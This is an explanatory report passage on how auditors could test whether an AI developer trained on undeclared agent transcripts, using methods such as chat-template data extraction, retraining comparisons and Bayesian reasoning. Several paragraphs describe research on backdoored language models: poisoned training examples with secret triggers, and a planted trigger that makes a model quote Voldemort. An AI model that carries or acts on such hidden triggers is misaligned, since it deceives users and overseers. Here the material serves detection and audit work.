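The auditor can try to make the model reproduce its training data instead of guessing what it contains. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the chat template, the format developers use for conversations. The template contains special markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, and models usually encounter these markers only in post-training. Anyone with the weights can give the model just the opening markers of a user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself, often followed by an answer.

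Barbero and colleagues suspected that the results would resemble post-training data. Their method works as follows:

1. They give the model the opening markers and let it write freely, repeating this many times.
2. A separate model turns each output and each post-training record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. For each output, they find the record with the most similar embedding. They count the record as memorized if the similarity is above 0.95, a threshold they chose after reading examples.

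Researchers tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose supervised fine-tuning data contain 939,000 records. They generated 100,000 outputs and compared them with the post-training data by string similarity, which depends on how many characters have to change to turn one text into the other. By the usual threshold of 0.9, the model had memorized almost nothing. They then generated a million outputs and found far more matches by comparing embeddings instead. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted.

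In one example, OLMo 2 wrote an arithmetic question with the same correct answer and almost the same working as a training record, but with different wrong options. The string similarity was only 0.70, while the embedding similarity was 0.99. Embeddings are better at finding such near-copies, but an embedding match is weaker evidence of training on a particular record than a close string match, because a model that has learned this style of question from many examples might write a near-copy of one it never saw.

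The chat template made the outputs more like the fine-tuning data. Their average similarity to the closest record was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with only the marker that starts a text. Some records were much easier to recover than others, especially those with similar text in earlier training stages and those that appeared in several versions.

The outputs were also useful as training data. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of them, after some filtering, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on the outputs scored 78% on GSM8K, against 74% for the other, and had similar scores on most other benchmarks. It did worse on competition mathematics (17% against 21%) and on following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

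The researchers also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other developers had trained with RL from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model. In 100,000 outputs, the model reproduced some training questions word for word, each followed by reasoning and an answer. This is surprising because RL directly trains the model on its attempts, not on the questions. Many of the 142,770 training questions were also more probable than under the base model, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

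Barbero and colleagues don't know why this happens. Their comparison covers only questions used in training, so the increase may partly reflect a general tendency to write questions in that style. Some of the questions may also have been in Qwen 2.5's pre-training data. Even so, the result suggests that an auditor might be able to recover some RL tasks from a model's weights.

The researchers also trained a Qwen 2.5 model with RL on 57,000 public questions, extracted the same number of questions from the trained model, and used the extracted questions to train a fresh copy of the base model. The two trained models scored similarly on four mathematics benchmarks.

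Barbero and colleagues knew which datasets to search for matches. The auditor of the coding assistant would instead look for outputs with no close match in the declared data. Such an output might come from undeclared transcripts, but the model might also have generated it from general patterns or memorized it during pre-training. If the company built the assistant on another developer's base model, the auditor might have no pre-training data to search.

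Unmatched outputs would probably be common even if the declaration were complete. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average similarity was 0.892, below the 0.95 threshold, even though the researchers had the true fine-tuning data. An auditor who treated every output below the threshold as suspicious would wrongly accuse an honest developer. A loss test wouldn't help. The model generated the outputs from its own probabilities, so their loss would tend to be low whether or not they resembled training data.

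Details that recur across outputs would be more informative. Suppose that 40 of 100,000 outputs contain a call to a tool named `ws_patch_apply`, always with the same five field names, and that the tool appears neither in the declared data nor anywhere on the public web. The model is unlikely to have invented the same name and fields 40 times, so the auditor would have good reason to ask the company where they came from. Tool results might be harder to recover, since developers often exclude them from the training loss.

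Security researchers have a similar problem when they look for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. An attacker can install one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with backdoors tend to memorize these examples, which lets researchers extract them and reconstruct the trigger. However, when Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the method on a model they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorization (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). About 5% of that model's fine-tuning data contained the trigger, and hidden agent transcripts could make up a much smaller share.

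An auditor can also look for candidate training data by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that selects likely training data from a pool of text, using gradients that show how training on each text would change the base model's weights. Even when the selected texts included none of the real fine-tuning data, a new model trained on them did well at the same task. An auditor could apply the method to a pool of ordinary code and public agent transcripts. If the method selected mostly transcripts, the company might have used similar data, but the auditor couldn't conclude that it had used those particular transcripts.

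### Comparing with a retrained model

An auditor could test whether a model was trained on only the declared data, without searching for hidden records, by retraining on that data and comparing the result with the released model. If the declaration is true, the two models should differ only by chance.

This comparison works even if the auditor has none of the company's transcripts, because training on agent transcripts should improve a model's predictions on similar ones. In the fine-tuning experiment on educational texts, most of the improvement also appeared on similar texts left out of training. This effect, which is strictly generalization rather than memorization, makes it harder to identify individual training records, but it would help an auditor who only wants to know whether the company used a certain kind of data. The auditor could measure the model's loss on public agent transcripts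 or on newly written ones.

A single retrained model isn't enough, because even honest runs give different results. Suppose the auditor trains five models, and their average losses on 500 agent transcripts are 1.405, 1.409, 1.412, 1.414 and 1.420. The mean is 1.412 and the standard deviation is 0.0056. To judge a sixth model, the auditor has to allow for its own random variation as well as the uncertainty in the mean:

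t = (1.412 − the released model's loss) ÷ (0.0056 × √(1 + 1/5))

If the released model has a loss of 1.360, t is about 8.5 and the p-value is about 0.0005, assuming that losses from honest runs follow a bell curve. If the loss is 1.400, t is about 2 and the p-value is about 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Without the bell-curve assumption, the auditor can only rank the six models, and the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 6.

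Five full training runs would cost about five times as much as the original, which is unrealistic for a large model. Repeating only post-training would cost far less. But like other comparisons that start from a base model, it could miss agent transcripts that the company had already used in mid-training.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses partial retraining to test whether a text came from a particular model. The researchers repeat the last 1% to 10% of training several times, with the data in a different random order each time. They measure, in standard deviations, how much more probable the text is under the original model than under the retrained copies. An auditor could also use this design to estimate how much honest training runs vary.

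A large difference could also mean that the company misreported its settings or software. To check, the auditor can also measure the model's loss on ordinary code. A misreported learning rate should affect the loss on both ordinary code and agent transcripts, whereas training on hidden transcripts should mainly lower the loss on agent transcripts.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a comparison that takes less compute and doesn't require the declared data. They fine-tune a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ. The fine-tuning teaches the public model to imitate ordinary behaviour but includes no examples of any hidden behaviour.

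In one experiment, a model was trained to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The difference in activations on prompts that triggered the quotes was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On similar prompts that didn't trigger them, it was about 4 standard deviations above that average.

An auditor could match the two models on ordinary coding prompts and then test them on agent tasks. But the auditor couldn't tell from a large difference which data caused it, especially if the public model had also trained on agent transcripts. The method is also designed for behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, and agent training might change how the assistant handles ordinary code.

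### What a declaration has to cover for RL

The company can fix the data in advance for supervised training, but in RL each update changes the model and therefore the attempts it makes next. Two honest runs on the same tasks therefore produce different attempts, and a hash published before training can cover only the tasks. Comparing the model with a retrained one is also less precise, because small differences early in training can lead to different attempts later.

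Models can memorize text they wrote during RL. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on factual questions, with rewards based only on the final answer. They collected false statements the models made while reasoning towards correct answers and turned these statements into multiple-choice questions.

After training on the attempts containing these false statements, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from attempts on questions left out of training, the increase was only 0.17 points. Even when a model had corrected a false statement later in the same attempt, it memorized the statement almost as strongly as the others. An auditor given every question and reference answer a company used still wouldn't find where the model learned these false statements.

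For the coding assistant, a task such as "fix the failing test in this project" isn't an agent transcript. If the model has to answer in one reply, training on the task produces ordinary code. If the company gives the model a terminal and lets it work for 50 steps, the same task produces an agent transcript. To show what kind of training took place, a declaration would have to include:

- the tasks and the checkpoint from which RL started;
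- the environments, meaning the tools, files and software the model could use and any network access;
- the reward code and the weights of any model that scored attempts;
- the sampling settings, the number of attempts per task and the rules for discarding attempts;
- the rollouts, which are the attempts themselves, with their scores and the updates that used them.

The company could commit to the first four before training and publish hashes of the rollouts as training progresses. Storing the rollouts should be manageable. If the model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and each attempt has 20,000 tokens, the total is 3.2 billion tokens, or about 13 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

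The auditor could partly check the rollouts against the checkpoints. If a checkpoint generated a rollout by sampling directly from its own probabilities, its average loss on the tokens it wrote should be close to its average entropy, or uncertainty, at those positions. A rollout from a different model would often have a higher loss. This check might expose false rollouts, but it would not reveal rollouts that the company left out.

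*Rufus-Air* (2026) is an open, eight-stage recipe for post-training that starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9.01 million records. A hash of the fine-tuning file would cover only that first stage. It would leave out the later stages, including three that train the model to use tools in specialized environments for general agent tasks, coding and search.

Environments are fewer than training records and easier to inspect, so an auditor could read the reward code and see which behavior it rewards. But a company can leave an environment out of its declaration, just as it can leave out a file.

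### A worked case with 5,000 hidden transcripts

Suppose the company trained its coding assistant on a million declared files and also on 5,000 private agent transcripts during supervised fine-tuning. Each transcript has 10,000 tokens, but the model learned to predict only the 2,000 that an agent wrote, so the hidden training covers 10 million tokens. The number of transcripts is 0.5% of the number of declared files, and would be less than 0.06% of the number of fine-tuning records in *Rufus-Air*.

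If an employee leaked the transcripts, the auditor could probably detect that the model was trained on them. According to the dataset inference formula, 5,000 used transcripts and 5,000 comparable unused ones would give an 80% chance of detection at a false positive rate of 0.001, even if the AUC on single transcripts were only 0.522. This assumes that the transcripts are independent. Lack of access to the hidden data is therefore a bigger obstacle than the amount of it.

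Without a leak, the auditor could expect these results:

| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Comparing the declared file with its hash | Match, as for an honest company |
| Membership and dataset inference on declared files | Positive, as for an honest company |
| Order test on the declared data | Positive, as for an honest company |
| Recall of SWE-bench tasks | Possibly positive, but no evidence of agent training |
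| Membership tests on public agent transcripts | Negative, because the company used private ones |
| Sampling from the chat template | Perhaps some repeated tool names or formats worth investigating |
| Comparison with retrained models | Possibly an unusually low loss on agent transcripts |
| Checks on the training record | Uncertain, depending on where the company hid the transcripts |

To pass the last test, the company would have to hide the transcripts inside the training it reported. If it trained on them after the last reported checkpoint, that checkpoint wouldn't match the released weights. Putting all 5,000 transcripts into one segment of 55,000 files would add 9% more records, which the auditor might notice by re-running that segment. Spreading them over 18 segments would add only about 0.5% to each.

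Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change the auditor's opinion. Suppose the auditor thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance the company hid agent transcripts. Out of 1,000 similar companies, 100 would have hidden such transcripts and 900 would be honest. The auditor tests each company's model on public agent transcripts. Assume the test is positive for 15% of the companies that hid transcripts, since most of them used private ones, and for 1% of the honest companies.

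The test is then negative for 85 companies that hid transcripts and 891 honest ones. The probability that a company with a negative result hid transcripts is 85 / (85 + 891), or 8.7%. The negative result lowers the auditor's estimate by little more than one percentage point.

The next table applies the same calculation to other results, each time starting from 10%. All the rates are invented.

| Result | Rate if the company hid transcripts | Rate if it is honest | Probability that it hid transcripts |
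|---|---|---|---|
| Declared files pass the inclusion tests | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| No trace of public agent transcripts | 85% | 99% | 8.7% |
| Trace of public agent transcripts | 15% | 1% | 63% |
| Loss on agent transcripts similar to that of retrained models | 20% | 99% | 2.2% |
| Loss on agent transcripts unusually low | 80% | 1% | 90% |

Passing the inclusion tests doesn't change the probability that a company hid transcripts, because companies pass equally often whether or not they hid any. A positive result from tests on public transcripts is much more informative than a negative one. The comparison with retrained models is informative either way, but only if it really detects 80% of companies that hid transcripts.

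The auditor could check that figure by adding 5,000 agent transcripts to some of the retraining runs and seeing how often the comparison detects them. The 15% figure is harder to check because it depends on how often companies that hide agent data use public collections. If the 15% figure were 60%, a negative result would lower the probability to 4.3% instead of 8.7%.
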